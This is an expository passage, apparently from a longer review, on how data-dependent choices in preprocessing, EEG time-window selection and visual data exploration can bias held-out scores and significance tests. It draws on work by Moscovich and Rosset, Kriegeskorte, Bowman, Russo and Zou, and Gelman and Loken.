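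The two sets of results are compatible, mostly because they come from very different data. Moscovich and Rosset's simulations of variance filtering had between 1.7 and 5 features per training example. The median dataset in Roth's collection had roughly 0.01 features per example (18 features and about 1,900 examples). A mean or standard deviation computed from 1,500 examples hardly changes when the analyst adds 400 held-out ones, so they have almost no influence on the step.

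The outcome measures also differ. Moscovich and Rosset measured squared error, which changes whenever predictions become larger or smaller. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks the examples, which a slight change of scale seldom affects. Averaging over many datasets also hides biases that are positive in some and negative in others, and in Sharma's experiment, rescaling raised the AUC in four of the eight.

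A step can also be harmless because its result hardly depends on the sample. Moscovich and Rosset tried variance filtering on data about superconductors, with 82 chemical properties as features. They drew 20 materials at random from the original data 1,000 times, each time picking the ten properties with the highest variance. They got the same ten properties in 995 of the draws, because the properties have very different scales. The held-out materials could therefore hardly influence the choice, so the bias should be close to zero. A gap between validation error and true error appeared only when they standardised the properties first, which made the variances equal and left the filter to pick on chance differences. Standardising before variance filtering is poor practice, so the example shows a possible problem more than a typical one.

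Earlier work on gene data supports this, with one exception. Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, measured the percentage by which the error looks too low when an analyst performs a step on all the data before cross-validation. With five folds, the figure was 59% for picking five genes using the labels, but under 1% for the standard corrections that make gene measurements comparable between samples. A smaller test found a negligible effect for variance filtering and imputation. The exception was principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of features with a few weighted sums along which the samples vary most. The figure was 5% to 10% in most of those tests and much higher in some individual datasets, probably because one unusual sample among 50 can largely determine such a sum.

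Jaeger, Tierney and Simon (2020), in *When to Impute?*, make the best case for taking a label-free step before the split. Filling in missing values from similar examples is slow, and in their simulations repeating it in every fold took about 11 times as long as doing it once. They scored models by R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains. When all the examples came from one population, filling in the values once, before the split, biased the estimated R² by less than 0.003. When the new examples came from a group with different averages, the estimate was about 0.01 too high. Even then, the estimates varied less from sample to sample, so they were typically slightly closer to the truth than estimates from repeating the step in every fold. They still recommend repeating it to anyone who needs an unbiased score and can't rule out that new examples will differ from the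 training data.

Differences of this kind are the main reason to be careful with large datasets. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a survey of leakage, reports an experiment that shifted every feature in the test set by a growing amount. The model's accuracy fell as the shift grew when the scale was computed from the training data, but it stayed about the same when the scale was computed from all the data, because including the test data partly corrected for the shift.

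For most of these steps, computing the means, categories or list of features from the training folds alone takes almost no extra work, and Moscovich and Rosset recommend it as the default. There seems to be little reason to make an exception for rescaling, but using all the data to rescale a thousand similar examples is not a reason to distrust a result.

### When the examples to be predicted are already in hand

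The objection to label-free steps on all the data assumes that researchers will later use the model on new examples, which isn't always true. Suppose a team has 200 texts by known authors, wants to know who wrote 100 anonymous ones, and will never use the model on anything else. Computer scientists call this transductive learning. *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* (2009) defines it as a setting where the algorithm receives the labelled examples together with the unlabelled ones it must predict, and "no other test example is ever considered".

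The team can properly use all 300 texts to decide which word frequencies vary most, since it has all of them and the filter doesn't need the authors' names. It can then estimate its accuracy by cross-validation on the 200 labelled texts, keeping the same filter throughout. Moscovich and Rosset criticise this procedure, but the score is fair here because the held-out texts contributed to the filter just as the anonymous texts did. If the labelled and anonymous texts are alike, the held-out texts are a good stand-in for the anonymous ones. Recomputing the filter in each fold from the training texts alone would estimate the accuracy of a procedure the team isn't using.

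So the textbook's conclusion is right in this case, but for a different reason. The score is fair because the analyst treats the held-out examples the same way as the examples the model is for. This requires ignoring the labels, since nobody has the labels of the anonymous texts, but ignoring them isn't sufficient. *Don't Push the Button!* accepts scaling and feature selection on all the inputs in this setting, but it also describes a version of the authorship example where the score is unreliable. In that version, the team reduces its features with a method that uses the authors' names, and applies it to all the labelled texts, including those it will later score. Even the fair score stops applying if someone brings the team a 301st text.

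Analysts may be unsure which situation they are in, particularly with data from several hospitals. Korkmaz, Goksuluk and Karaismailoglu (2026), in *fastml*, simulated ten sites with 100 people each and one measurement per person. Each site's readings were off by its own constant amount, usually much larger than the differences between people. They trained a model on nine sites and scored it on the tenth. The AUC was 0.809 when they standardised the readings within each site before the split, and 0.651 when they computed a single scale from the nine training sites and applied it to the tenth.

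The higher score came from using the tenth site's own unlabelled readings to remove its constant error. Korkmaz and colleagues describe the gap as leakage into the training data, but that can't be right, because each site is scaled separately and the tenth site's readings never affect the other nine. A hospital that already has readings from 100 patients could make the same correction before its first prediction and could expect an AUC of about 0.81. A hospital that wants a prediction for its first patient has no average to subtract, so 0.65 is the better guide.

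## Choosing time windows from averaged recordings

Each person in the simulated hospitals had a single measurement, but a recording of the brain's electrical activity contains tens of thousands per trial. Analysts have to reduce these before comparing conditions or training a model, often by averaging the voltage over a time window.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. If 64 electrodes are each read 500 times a second, the recording contains 32,000 numbers for the first second after a picture appears. The brain's response to the picture is only a few millionths of a volt, and larger, unrelated fluctuations hide it in any one trial. Researchers therefore show many pictures, line up the recordings at the moment each picture appears, and average them. The unrelated fluctuations mostly cancel, leaving a curve called the event-related potential, which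 has a series of peaks. Names such as P1 and N1 give a peak's polarity (positive or negative) and its order or approximate timing. Averaging these curves over participants produces the grand average.

Testing all 32,000 numbers for a difference between two kinds of picture would produce about 1,600 false positives at the usual 5% threshold, and a correction strict enough to remove them would also hide many real effects. Averaging the voltage in one window at a few electrodes leaves a single number per person and condition. A window copied from an earlier study can miss the response, because the timing of a peak can vary between experiments. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, show two experiments of almost identical design in which the same peak came about 200 milliseconds later in one than the other. So researchers are tempted to look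 for the window in their own data.

### Three ways to pick a window

Suppose volunteers see faces and houses, and the analyst wants to know whether the brain responds differently to them. She could plot the grand averages for faces and for houses and take the window where the curves are furthest apart. She could instead average all the face and house trials together and centre the window on the peak of that curve. Or she could train a classifier to tell faces from houses in each of 20 windows and keep the window with the highest accuracy.

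An analyst who picks the time window with the largest difference or the best accuracy, and then reports that value, uses the same result both to choose the window and to measure the effect. Even if the brain responds identically to faces and houses, the two averaged curves will differ somewhere by chance. If the analyst tests ten independent windows at the 5% level, the probability that at least one shows a significant difference is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

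A peak in the average of all trials shows that the voltage was high at that moment, but not whether faces or houses contributed more to it, so a window placed there doesn't necessarily favour a difference between them. Whether it does depends on how the analyst computes the average and on how noisy the two conditions are.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call the reuse double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* as "the use of the same data set for selection and selective analysis". They write that it distorts the results unless the reported statistic would be independent of the selection criterion if there were no effect.

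Their main example comes from brain imaging. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using data from all the runs of the experiment, the researchers selected the points in one brain region whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same analysis.

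When they selected the points using data independent of the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding was spurious. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

Selection can bias a test even when it uses a different comparison from the one being tested. In a simulation, the same researchers made a brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a strict correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B inside it. A was significantly more active than B in 20 of 100 runs, when five would be expected by chance. This happened because points where noise raised A were more likely to pass the selection.

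Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Another 20 papers gave too little detail to tell. The researchers don't conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small or may affect only a side result.

### Significant effects from randomly sorted trials

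Luck and Gaspelin (2017) demonstrated the problem for time windows in *How to get statistically significant effects in any ERP experiment*. They used real recordings from 12 healthy adults who had watched a stream of letters and digits. They split each person's 640 trials at random into 128 "repetitions" and 512 "non-repetitions", but told readers that the analysis compared letters that repeated the previous one with letters that did not. Because the split was random, any difference between the two sets had to be noise.

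In the grand averages, the P1 peak nevertheless looked larger for repetitions, especially on the right side of the head, and so did the P2 peak at electrodes further back. So Luck and Gaspelin measured the mean voltage from 50 to 150 milliseconds for the P1, and from 150 to 250 milliseconds at the central and parietal electrodes for the P2. Both effects were significant (p = 0.031 for the P1 on the right side, and p = 0.026 for the P2). They could have written a plausible paper about how quickly the brain detects repetition.

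Luck and Gaspelin call the cause "multiple implicit comparisons". An analyst who looks for a gap between two curves is comparing them at every time point and electrode, even if she later runs only one or two tests. When they ran all the tests explicitly, many were significant, but none remained significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

However, the demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of the window. Each of their analyses tested seven effects, such as the difference between trial types and whether that difference varied between the two sides of the head. They calculated that two such analyses would produce at least one false positive about half the time even with windows fixed beforehand. The demonstration also uses a single dataset, so it shows that false positives can easily arise but not how often looking at the curves produces them.

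Brooks, Zoumpoulaki and Bowman, in *Data-driven region-of-interest selection without inflating Type I error rate*, measured this more directly. They simulated 10,000 experiments with realistic EEG noise and no difference between two conditions, each with 16 participants and 50 trials per participant. In every experiment, they ran one test at the extreme point of the difference between the two grand averages. About 75% of the tests were significant, the same rate an analyst would get by picking the best of 27 independent tests. The rate was lower when they averaged over a wider window around that point, and it rose towards 100% as they searched more electrodes.

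### A window from the average of all trials

Their remedy is to take the window from an average that ignores the conditions:

1. Put every trial from every participant and both conditions into one set.
2. Average the whole set into a single curve.
3. Find a feature of the curve by a rule fixed beforehand, such as the lowest point between 150 and 200 milliseconds.
4. Measure each participant's voltage there in each condition, and run the test.

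In the same simulations, about 5% of tests were then false positives, the intended rate, regardless of the window's width or the number of electrodes.

Averaging the two grand averages is convenient because EEG software has usually computed them already. This gives the same curve when the conditions have equal numbers of trials, but it brings back the false positives when they don't. The table gives the false positive rates in simulations with 32 electrodes, where the smaller condition had 10 trials per participant.

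| Trials in the larger condition | Window from the average of the two averages | Window from all trials pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| 40 | 55.7% | 5.1% |
| 80 | 85.4% | 4.5% |

Unequal numbers are common in practice. Researchers discard trials with blinks, compare rare pictures with frequent ones, or compare correct answers with mistakes.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues had already described the reason. An average over few trials is noisier than an average over many. If the two conditions' averages are weighted equally, the combined curve tends to peak where noise raised the average of the condition with fewer trials, so that condition's response looks larger there than the other's.

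Bowman and colleagues proved that pooling the trials removes this bias. Suppose the conditions have N₁ and N₂ trials, N in total, and the noise in a single trial has variance s². If the conditions do not differ, the averages A₁ and A₂ vary around the same true value with variances s²/N₁ and s²/N₂. The test uses D = A₁ − A₂. The bias arises if the curve used to pick the window tends to be high where D is high, which the covariance of the curve and D measures.

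- For all trials pooled, the curve is (N₁A₁ + N₂A₂)/N. Its covariance with D is (N₁/N)(s²/N₁) − (N₂/N)(s²/N₂) = s²/N − s²/N = 0.
- For the average of the two averages, the curve is (A₁ + A₂)/2. Its covariance with D is ½(s²/N₁ − s²/N₂), which is zero only if N₁ = N₂.

In the pooled curve, the smaller condition's average has more noise but gets less weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. With the average of averages, the correlation between the noise in the curve and D is (N₂ − N₁)/N, which would be 0.6 for the 512 and 128 trials in Luck and Gaspelin's example.

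The proof assumes that trials are independent and that the noise is equally strong in both conditions. Bowman and colleagues also simulated noise that carried over from one trial to the next and found no bias in the pooled window.

Unequal noise does break the method. If the single-trial variances are s₁² and s₂², the covariance for the pooled curve becomes (s₁² − s₂²)/N. The noisier condition then influences the curve more, which might happen when a study compares patients with healthy volunteers. With equal trial numbers and noise twice as strong in one condition, the correlation with D is again 0.6. Brooks and colleagues found false-positive rates of 6% to 10% at that noise ratio with one electrode and a clear peak, and up to 30% with 32 electrodes. A strong peak gives some protection because noise can't move it far. Brooks and colleagues advise against the method when the noise in one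 condition is more than 1.5 times as strong as in the other.

A pooled window can also miss real effects. If the response comes earlier in one condition than in the other, the pooled curve may peak at a time when neither condition does. If the response is positive in one condition and equally negative in the other, the pooled curve is flat where the difference is greatest. The method is sensitive, however, when the conditions share a strong peak that differs only in size. Bowman and colleagues simulated 40 experiments with a real difference of this kind. The pooled window detected it in 25, compared with 14 for the usual method of testing all times and electrodes with a correction.

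Some researchers use both kinds of window in one study. In *Electrophysiological correlates of the interplay between low-level visual features and emotional content* (2018), Schindler, Schettino and Pourtois showed 40 people negative and neutral words in different sizes and contrasts. They located three components of the brain's response in the average of all conditions. They located a fourth, a negative deflection about 200 milliseconds after the word appears, in the difference between negative and neutral words. They found an effect of emotion only on the fourth component.

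The emotion effect may well be real, since earlier studies had reported it. But the choice of electrodes favoured those where negative and neutral words happened to differ in these 40 people, so its size is probably exaggerated. The findings about word size and contrast are much more reliable, because the electrodes were chosen from data averaged over both.

### What carries over to prediction

These results concern significance tests, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier's held-out score. The average of all trials weights each trial equally, so an analyst could compute it without knowing which trials showed faces. Like the variance filter, it therefore can't inflate the score when the labels are random. The average of the two conditions' averages does depend on the labels, because each trial's weight depends on how many others share its label.

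Unequal noise between conditions remains a problem, even though the pooled average never uses the labels. Chance deflections in the noisier condition shift the window towards times when that condition's trials happened to have high voltage. A classifier trained on that window learns to associate high voltage with the noisier condition. This association also holds in the held-out trials, because the average used to choose the window included them, but it may not hold in new trials.

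Choosing the window with the largest difference or the best accuracy directly uses the held-out trials' labels, so it can inflate the score just as choosing features on the whole dataset does. Two published EEG studies chose windows in these ways.

### Windows from average waveforms

In *The Effect of Static and Dynamic Visual Stimulations on Error Detection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) wanted to detect from EEG whether a person had just seen a mistake, which could help a brain-controlled device correct itself. Nineteen volunteers watched a red ball that was supposed to move towards a green one and did so in 60% of trials. The ball jumped to its new place in the static version of the task and glided there in the dynamic version.

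The researchers averaged all trials of all participants and divided the second after the movement began into five stretches, one for each component of the waveform. Next they tested which components differed between correct and wrong movements. In the static task, four of the five did. In the dynamic task, only the last three did. They built one combined window from each of these sets and added the first and second halves of the epoch, making nine windows in all. Finally, they trained a linear classifier for each participant and scored it by ten-fold cross-validation in every window. These are the accuracies for the four longest windows:

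| Window | Static task | Dynamic task |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 ms | 75.5% | 67.9% |
| 500–1,000 ms | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 0–200 and 300–1,000 ms (components that differed in the static task) | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| 300–1,000 ms (components that differed in the dynamic task) | 77.7% | 77.1% |

Always answering "correct" would score 60%.

Held-out trials were part of the data that showed which components differed, and their scores also determined which of the nine windows came out best. This probably inflated accuracy only slightly. Each task had 480 trials per person, or about 9,000 in total, so chance moves an average accuracy of 79% by only about 0.4 points. Even if all nine windows had been equally good, the best score would have exceeded the true accuracy by roughly 0.6 points. The candidate windows were also few, broad and the same for everyone, which left little room to fit noise.

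The evidence for which window is best is weaker. Xu and colleagues point out that the classifier did best on the components that had differed in the waveforms. But both analyses used the same trials, so the classifier's results can't independently confirm the waveform analysis. Scores for the two combined windows also differed by only about 1.2 points in each task, which was not significant, although 15 of the 19 participants did better with the favoured window in the static task and 17 did in the dynamic one. The researchers didn't score the complete second, which would have shown whether leaving anything out helped. They could have removed the doubt by repeating the component tests inside each training fold.

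### A window length chosen by accuracy

Jan, de Vega and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Deep Learning on a Few EEG Electrodes during Resting State*, tried to recognise depression from EEG recorded while people sat with their eyes closed. They had usable recordings from 49 students, 25 with high scores on a depression questionnaire and 24 with low ones. No event marks the time in such a recording, so the question was how many seconds to use. They made four choices in sequence, each by comparing cross-validated accuracy on the same students:

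1. The length of the window, from nine options between 1 and 17 seconds. They chose 15 seconds.
2. The electrodes, from 26 groups that correspond to different brain areas. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 98.7%, and they kept a group of three electrodes that shared the top score.
3. The features, from six combinations of measures of how irregular the signal is.
4. The classifier, from six types. They kept two neural networks.

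They then tuned the two networks and tested them on the same recordings they had used throughout. Both scored 100%, but this is almost no evidence of how the networks would perform on new people, because every choice had already favoured these 49 people.

Accuracy could also have risen with window length simply because of how the researchers split the data. They cut each recording into one-second pieces and divided the pieces at random between training and test sets. With a one-second window, each student supplied one piece, so every test piece came from a student who was not in the training set. With a 15-second window, each student supplied 15 pieces, and a typical test piece had about 13 others from the same student in the training set. Pieces from one student share that student's quirks, which the classifier could learn in training and use on the test pieces.

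The comparison of lengths used a logistic regression on two features, which has too few parameters to easily memorise 49 people, so overlap is unlikely to explain all of its high accuracy, though the later neural networks could have memorised them. In the electrode comparison, the published table lists the same four electrodes under two brain areas, with accuracies of 74.0% and 96.1%, so at least one of those rows must be wrong.

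Jan and colleagues recognised that a perfect score might reflect some peculiarity of their own laboratory, so they tested the trained networks on 75 people without depression and 30 with it from a public database. They reported an accuracy of about 99%. Such a result on new people, recorded with different equipment, would answer most of the objections above.

The published figures don't fit that sample, however. The accuracy, the precision (the share of positive answers that were right) and the recall (the share of positive cases that the model found) together determine what share of the test cases were positive. For both networks, that share is 49%. In the public sample, it would be 71% if "positive" meant no depression and 29% if it meant depression. Among the study's own students, 24 of 49 had low depression scores, which is 49%. Unless the researchers balanced the public sample in a way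 they didn't describe, the figures of about 99% seem to come from the students on whom they had chosen the window, the electrodes, the features and the classifiers.

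## Visual inspection and tuning compared

Researchers often assume that choosing features from a plot inflates held-out scores less than tuning does, because an analyst who never sees the options' scores is less likely to pick the one that scored highest on the held-out examples by chance.

In EEG simulations by Brooks and colleagues, choosing a time window from the average pooled across conditions did not bias the results, but choosing the window where two conditions differed most did. An analyst could make either choice by eye, without computing a score.

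In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2016) develop a theory of how much a choice made after seeing the data can bias the reported result. They introduce it with two imaginary data scientists.

### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob have the same data on 1,000 people. Each person has three weight measurements, taken at different times, and activity readings for 2,000 genes. Both want to find a gene whose activity is correlated with weight change.

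Before opening the data, Alice decides to study only the change between the first and third weighing. She computes the correlation between each gene and that change, and reports the gene with the highest correlation. That correlation will usually be lower in a new study, because it was the highest partly by chance.

Bob explores the data by plotting the average activity of all the genes at each time point. He sees little difference between the first two time points and a large jump between the second and third, so he studies the weight change over that interval. He then notices that half of the genes always have low activity and drops them. Finally, he computes the correlations for the remaining 1,000 genes and reports the highest.

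Bob let the data guide three choices and Alice only one, so under a rule against looking at the data, his analysis would be worse than hers. Russo and Zou suspect that his first look did much less damage than his last step. Standard corrections for multiple tests can account for Alice's search, but they work poorly for Bob's because each of his steps depended on what he saw in the one before.

### A limit on the bias

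Russo and Zou prove that

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I(T; φ)),

or |bias| ≤ σ√(2I) for short. The symbols mean the following:

- **φ_i** is the result of analysis i on the data at hand. For Alice, it is the correlation of one gene with weight change. For someone choosing a time window, it could be the held-out accuracy with window i. The plain φ stands for the whole list of results.
- **μ_i** is the average of φ_i over many new datasets of the same kind.
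- **T** is the analysis that the analyst ends up reporting.
- **E** is the average over repetitions of the whole study, including the choice. The left side is therefore the average amount by which the reported result misses its true value.
- **σ** is the size of the noise in a single result. If the results follow a normal distribution, σ is their standard deviation. More generally, extreme results must be no more common than under a normal distribution with that standard deviation. For accuracy on 100 test examples, σ is at most 5 points.
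- **I(T; φ)** is the mutual information between the choice and the results, which Russo and Zou call information usage.

Information usage, I, is the average amount by which seeing the results of all the analyses reduces someone's uncertainty about which one the analyst will report. If three analyses are equally likely to be reported, the uncertainty before seeing the results is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) If the analyst chose in advance, the results don't help anyone guess her choice, and I is 0. If she always reports the highest result, anyone who sees the results can identify her choice with certainty. For a choice among m options, I cannot exceed ln m.

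The proof measures how much selection distorts the reported results. Suppose the result of analysis i is too high by Δ on average when the analyst reports it. Raising the average of a normal variable by Δ changes its distribution by at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. The average of these changes over the analyses she might report can't exceed I, so the average of Δ² is at most 2σ²I. Taking the square root gives the bound.

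The table applies it to choices among equally good options. The last column gives the average bias if the results are independent and normally distributed and the analyst reports the highest one.

| Options | Largest possible I | Limit on the bias | Bias from reporting the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 time windows | 1.1 nats | 1.5σ | 0.85σ |
| 20 time windows | 3.0 nats | 2.4σ | 1.9σ |
| 2,000 genes | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ | 3.4σ |

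For Alice, σ is about 0.03, so if no gene has any real link to weight change, her best gene will show a correlation of about 0.11.

In the worst case, Bob's plots guided him as well as the correlations themselves would have. He would then be choosing among 6,000 combinations of three intervals and 2,000 genes, which allows up to 8.7 nats of information and a bias of up to 4.2σ. Adding the choice of interval to the gene search raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 4.2σ, because the limit grows with the square root of the information. For an analyst who makes no other choice, the same three-way choice could add up to 1.5σ. Choosing an interval therefore adds little bias compared with searching thousands of features, but it can be the main source of bias in an otherwise clean study.

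### What the plot reveals about the reported result

Bob's actual bias could be lower than Alice's. Russo and Zou use variance filtering to explain why. Suppose a researcher measures many molecules in n samples, picks the one that varies most, and reports its average level. The choice depends entirely on the data, but when the measurements are normally distributed, a molecule's sample variance carries no information about the error in its sample average, so I = 0 and the bias is also 0.

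This guarantee covers only the reported average, which is why variance filtering could still bias the regression error in Moscovich and Rosset's simulations. The guarantee also requires normally distributed data. When the measurements have a long upper tail, samples with a large variance tend to have a large average too, so the filter tends to keep averages that are too high.

Bob's first plot resembles the variance filter. It showed average gene activity, and he later reported a correlation. In normal data, sample averages are independent of sample correlations, so neither his choice of interval nor dropping genes with low average activity adds bias. Dropping those genes leaves him 1,000 to search instead of 2,000, which limits his bias to 3.7σ, compared with 3.9σ for Alice. Real gene data are not exactly normal, so looking at the plots probably added some bias, but much less than his search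 for the best gene.

In another of Russo and Zou's examples, an analyst plots the data and counts the clusters. The plot shows every data point, but she takes only one number from it, and nothing she does based on that number can carry more information about the noise than the number itself. If the clusters are well separated, she would count the same number in nearly every repetition of the study. If she would count four clusters in 99 repetitions out of 100, and three or five in the other, I is at most 0.06 nats and the bias at most 0.35σ. If the clusters were so vague that she was equally likely to count any number from two to six, the bias would be at most 1.8σ.

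A plot is much more dangerous when it shows the numbers the analyst will report. Perry, Panigrahi and colleagues (2024) studied a routine example in *Inference on the proportion of variance explained in principal component analysis*. In principal component analysis, each component is a weighted sum of the features, and a scree plot shows how much of the variation each component explains. Analysts look for the "elbow" where the curve flattens, keep the components before it, and report how much variation those components explain.

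Perry and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets in which no component explained anything real, then used a formula for finding the elbow to choose how many components to keep. Tests that ignored this choice gave too many false positives, particularly for the later components. In another simulated dataset, where the formula kept five components, the usual confidence interval for the fifth missed the true value. The choice had little effect on components well before the elbow, since the analyst would have kept those anyway.

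Researchers who chose components with a formula could correct their tests and intervals because they knew exactly which datasets would lead the formula to keep a given component. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews such corrections for a growing range of formal selection rules. A person's judgement of where a curve bends is harder to correct for because nobody can write down the rule behind it.

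*The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) compares visual inspection and tuning on one scale, the correlation ρ between the analyst's impressions of how good the options are and the noise in the scores she will report. Suppose she forms these impressions from a plot and picks the option that looks best. If the options are independent, her average bias is ρ times the bias from picking the option with the best score. Tuning corresponds to ρ = 1, and a harmless look to ρ = 0. With 20 windows, 100 test examples and a model that is only guessing, tuning inflates the accuracy by about 9 points, and choosing from a plot with ρ = 0.2 inflates it by about 2.

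Analysts rarely know ρ, but they do know what was on the plot:

| What the plot shows | Link to the noise in the held-out score |
|---|---|
| The training examples only | None, if they are independent of the test examples |
| An average of all trials pooled, without labels | None or weak, if the noise is equal in all conditions |
| Features with labels, or the gap between conditions | Strong |
| The held-out scores themselves | Complete, since this is tuning |

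### How many options, and how many rounds

The number of options also matters, but so does the correlation between them. Ten heavily overlapping windows share most of their noise, so choosing among them adds little bias. Biau shows that if the noise in every pair of options has correlation r, the bias is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent options. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the bias.

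Real differences between the options also reduce the bias. Russo and Zou simulated reporting the highest of 1,000 results, only one of which had a real effect. As that effect grew from one to four standard deviations, that result was chosen more consistently and the bias fell. Choosing an obvious window is therefore fairly safe, even from a plot of the differences between conditions, because almost any repetition of the study would lead to the same choice.

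The third factor is the number of rounds. Russo and Zou show that the limits on information add up from one look to the next, so an analyst can work within a total limit. One look that offers three options reveals at most 1.1 nats of information, and ten such looks reveal at most 11, so a series of plots can be harmful even if each one seems harmless.

How an analyst looks at her data therefore matters less than what she sees, how many options she has, and how often she looks again. What she sees comes first, because if a plot carries no information about the noise in the held-out score, having many options or looking many times won't inflate that score.

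The bound gives only an upper limit on the bias, so a large I does not prove that the score is inflated. In one of Russo and Zou's examples, the analyst uses the first analysis's result to decide which of the others to report. Her choice depends completely on noise, so I is as large as it can be. But the noise in the first result is independent of the result she reports, so the bias is zero.

### Applying this to harder cases

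Suppose an analyst plots 20 features, one per plot, with all 60 patients coloured by diagnosis, and picks the feature that separates the colours best. She has computed no score, but she has in effect ranked the features using everyone's labels, so the bias could approach 1.9σ. Tuning between only two features would inflate the score by less than 0.6σ. The bias is worst, and easy to miss, when a program has already picked those 20 features as the most promising of 10,000, because most of the selection happened before she looked.

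If the analyst plots only the training part, she can colour the plots by label, make as many as she likes, and choose whichever features look best. The noise in the test examples can't influence her choice, as long as no patient appears in both parts. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) recommends exploring the data for patterns and errors, but warns against looking closely at any test data at that stage.

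Cross-validation makes it harder to keep held-out data out of visual inspection, because every example is held out in one of the folds. With five folds, an analyst who has seen all the data can't forget a fifth of it before choosing a window for each fold. A program can repeat its choice using only each fold's training portion, but doing the same by eye would require a different analyst for every fold.

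An analyst may score her model, read through the test cases it got wrong, change something, and score it again on the same test set. From the errors, she learns which examples the model got right as well as its overall score. For 100 examples, that is up to 69 nats of information, and the bound would allow a bias of 59 points, which is too large to be a useful limit.

How much the fix inflates the score depends on what she changed. If one hospital had recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit and the others in Celsius, converting them should also help with new patients, so much of the improvement is probably real. If she added a rule because six of the errors happened to involve left-handed patients, the improvement may be entirely luck. She can't tell these cases apart from the second score. She is also more likely to look for mistakes after a low score than after a high one, so the mistakes that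 remain will tend to raise the score. She therefore needs new test data even after a genuine correction.

Russo and Zou mention a precaution from particle physics called blind analysis. Physicists make their choices on data they have disguised, for example by adding noise or switching labels, and use the original data only to compute the final result.

If an analyst glances at the plots twenty times and chooses among three options each time, the choices carry up to 22 nats of information, which limits the bias to 6.6σ. One of Biau's models gives a less pessimistic estimate. It defines the analysis by a series of yes-or-no decisions, so twenty decisions produce more than a million possible analyses. If the analyst makes every decision in the direction that raises the score, the bias is 3.6σ, or about 18 points on 100 test examples when the model is guessing. If what the analyst sees in the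 plots has only a 0.2 correlation with the better direction, the bias falls to 0.7σ, slightly less than the bias from tuning once among three windows.

A researcher can look at the training data twenty times without inflating the held-out score. If she needs to see results from the scoring data, adding random noise to each result reduces what she learns about that data. When the added noise is as large as the result's own noise, each look reveals at most 0.35 nats of information.

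Suppose an EEG specialist looks at the curves for faces and houses, chooses the window from 300 to 500 milliseconds, and explains that she always uses it. If that is true, she would have chosen the same window for any data, so I is 0. Looking at the curves did not inflate the held-out score, even though they showed the difference between the conditions.

It is hard to verify a researcher's assurance that an analysis was planned in advance. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, find such assurances implausible in the psychology papers they examined. They point out that a researcher with a firm plan could have registered it before seeing the data. They also compare two papers on the menstrual cycle published in the same journal in the same year. One counted days 6 to 14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days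 17 to 25, so any standard choice in the field is evidently flexible.

So the specialist should ask herself whether she would have moved the window if the peak had come at 600 milliseconds. If so, her choice depends on the data, though less than the choice of someone with no prior expectation. The simplest solution is to write down the window before opening the plot.

### Why one look can be many comparisons

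Gelman and Loken argue that the number of tests a researcher ran is the wrong thing to count, even if she looked at the data once, chose one window and computed one score. They distinguish "fishing", in which she runs many tests and reports the best, from running one test when different data would have led her to run another. They think the second is much more common, and that researchers who do it feel unfairly accused of fishing.

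Their example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths question when it is about health care, and Republicans when it is about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. She can also exclude independents or compare partisans with everyone else. Whatever the data look like, one of these analyses will seem the natural choice, and she will run only that one.

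Looking at the data before choosing a test raises the false positive rate, even if the researcher runs only one test. Suppose there is no real effect, and a researcher plots the data for men and women, then tests whichever group shows the stronger pattern at the 5% level. Her chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if she had tested both groups and reported the better result.

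Russo and Zou's theory supports this argument, because information usage also depends on what the analyst would have done with other data. But it also shows that some of these forks bias results much more than others. Rubin's *the garden of forking paths*, a summary of a 2017 paper on the same problem, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if that improves Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the questions agree. This is a forking path, since another sample might have led her to keep the question. But alpha doesn't measure how the questionnaire relates to the outcome, so the noise in her final result has only a limited influence on her decision. Dropping the question because the effect then looked larger would bias the result much more.

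Experiments confirm that people readily see patterns in noise. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, 2018) gave 28 analysts an interactive plotting tool and samples from artificial populations, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the insights the analysts reported were false. In an earlier study, *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), users treated even slight differences between charts as findings and based their next steps on them.

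Both experiments show how often people at a screen make comparisons without recording them, and an analyst would need that record to count her options. Neither experiment measured a model's held-out score. Charts that display the uncertainty in the data can help somewhat. In Sarma, Pu and colleagues' *Odds and insights* (2024), participants made fewer false discoveries with such charts than when nobody corrected for the number of comparisons.

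### Whether anyone can audit a glance

Tuning leaves a record, so a reader can check how many settings a program tried and how each one scored, and can run the search again on shuffled labels. The lack of such a record for visual inspection is a reasonable argument for preferring a fully automated search repeated inside each training fold, even if visual inspection would have used less information.

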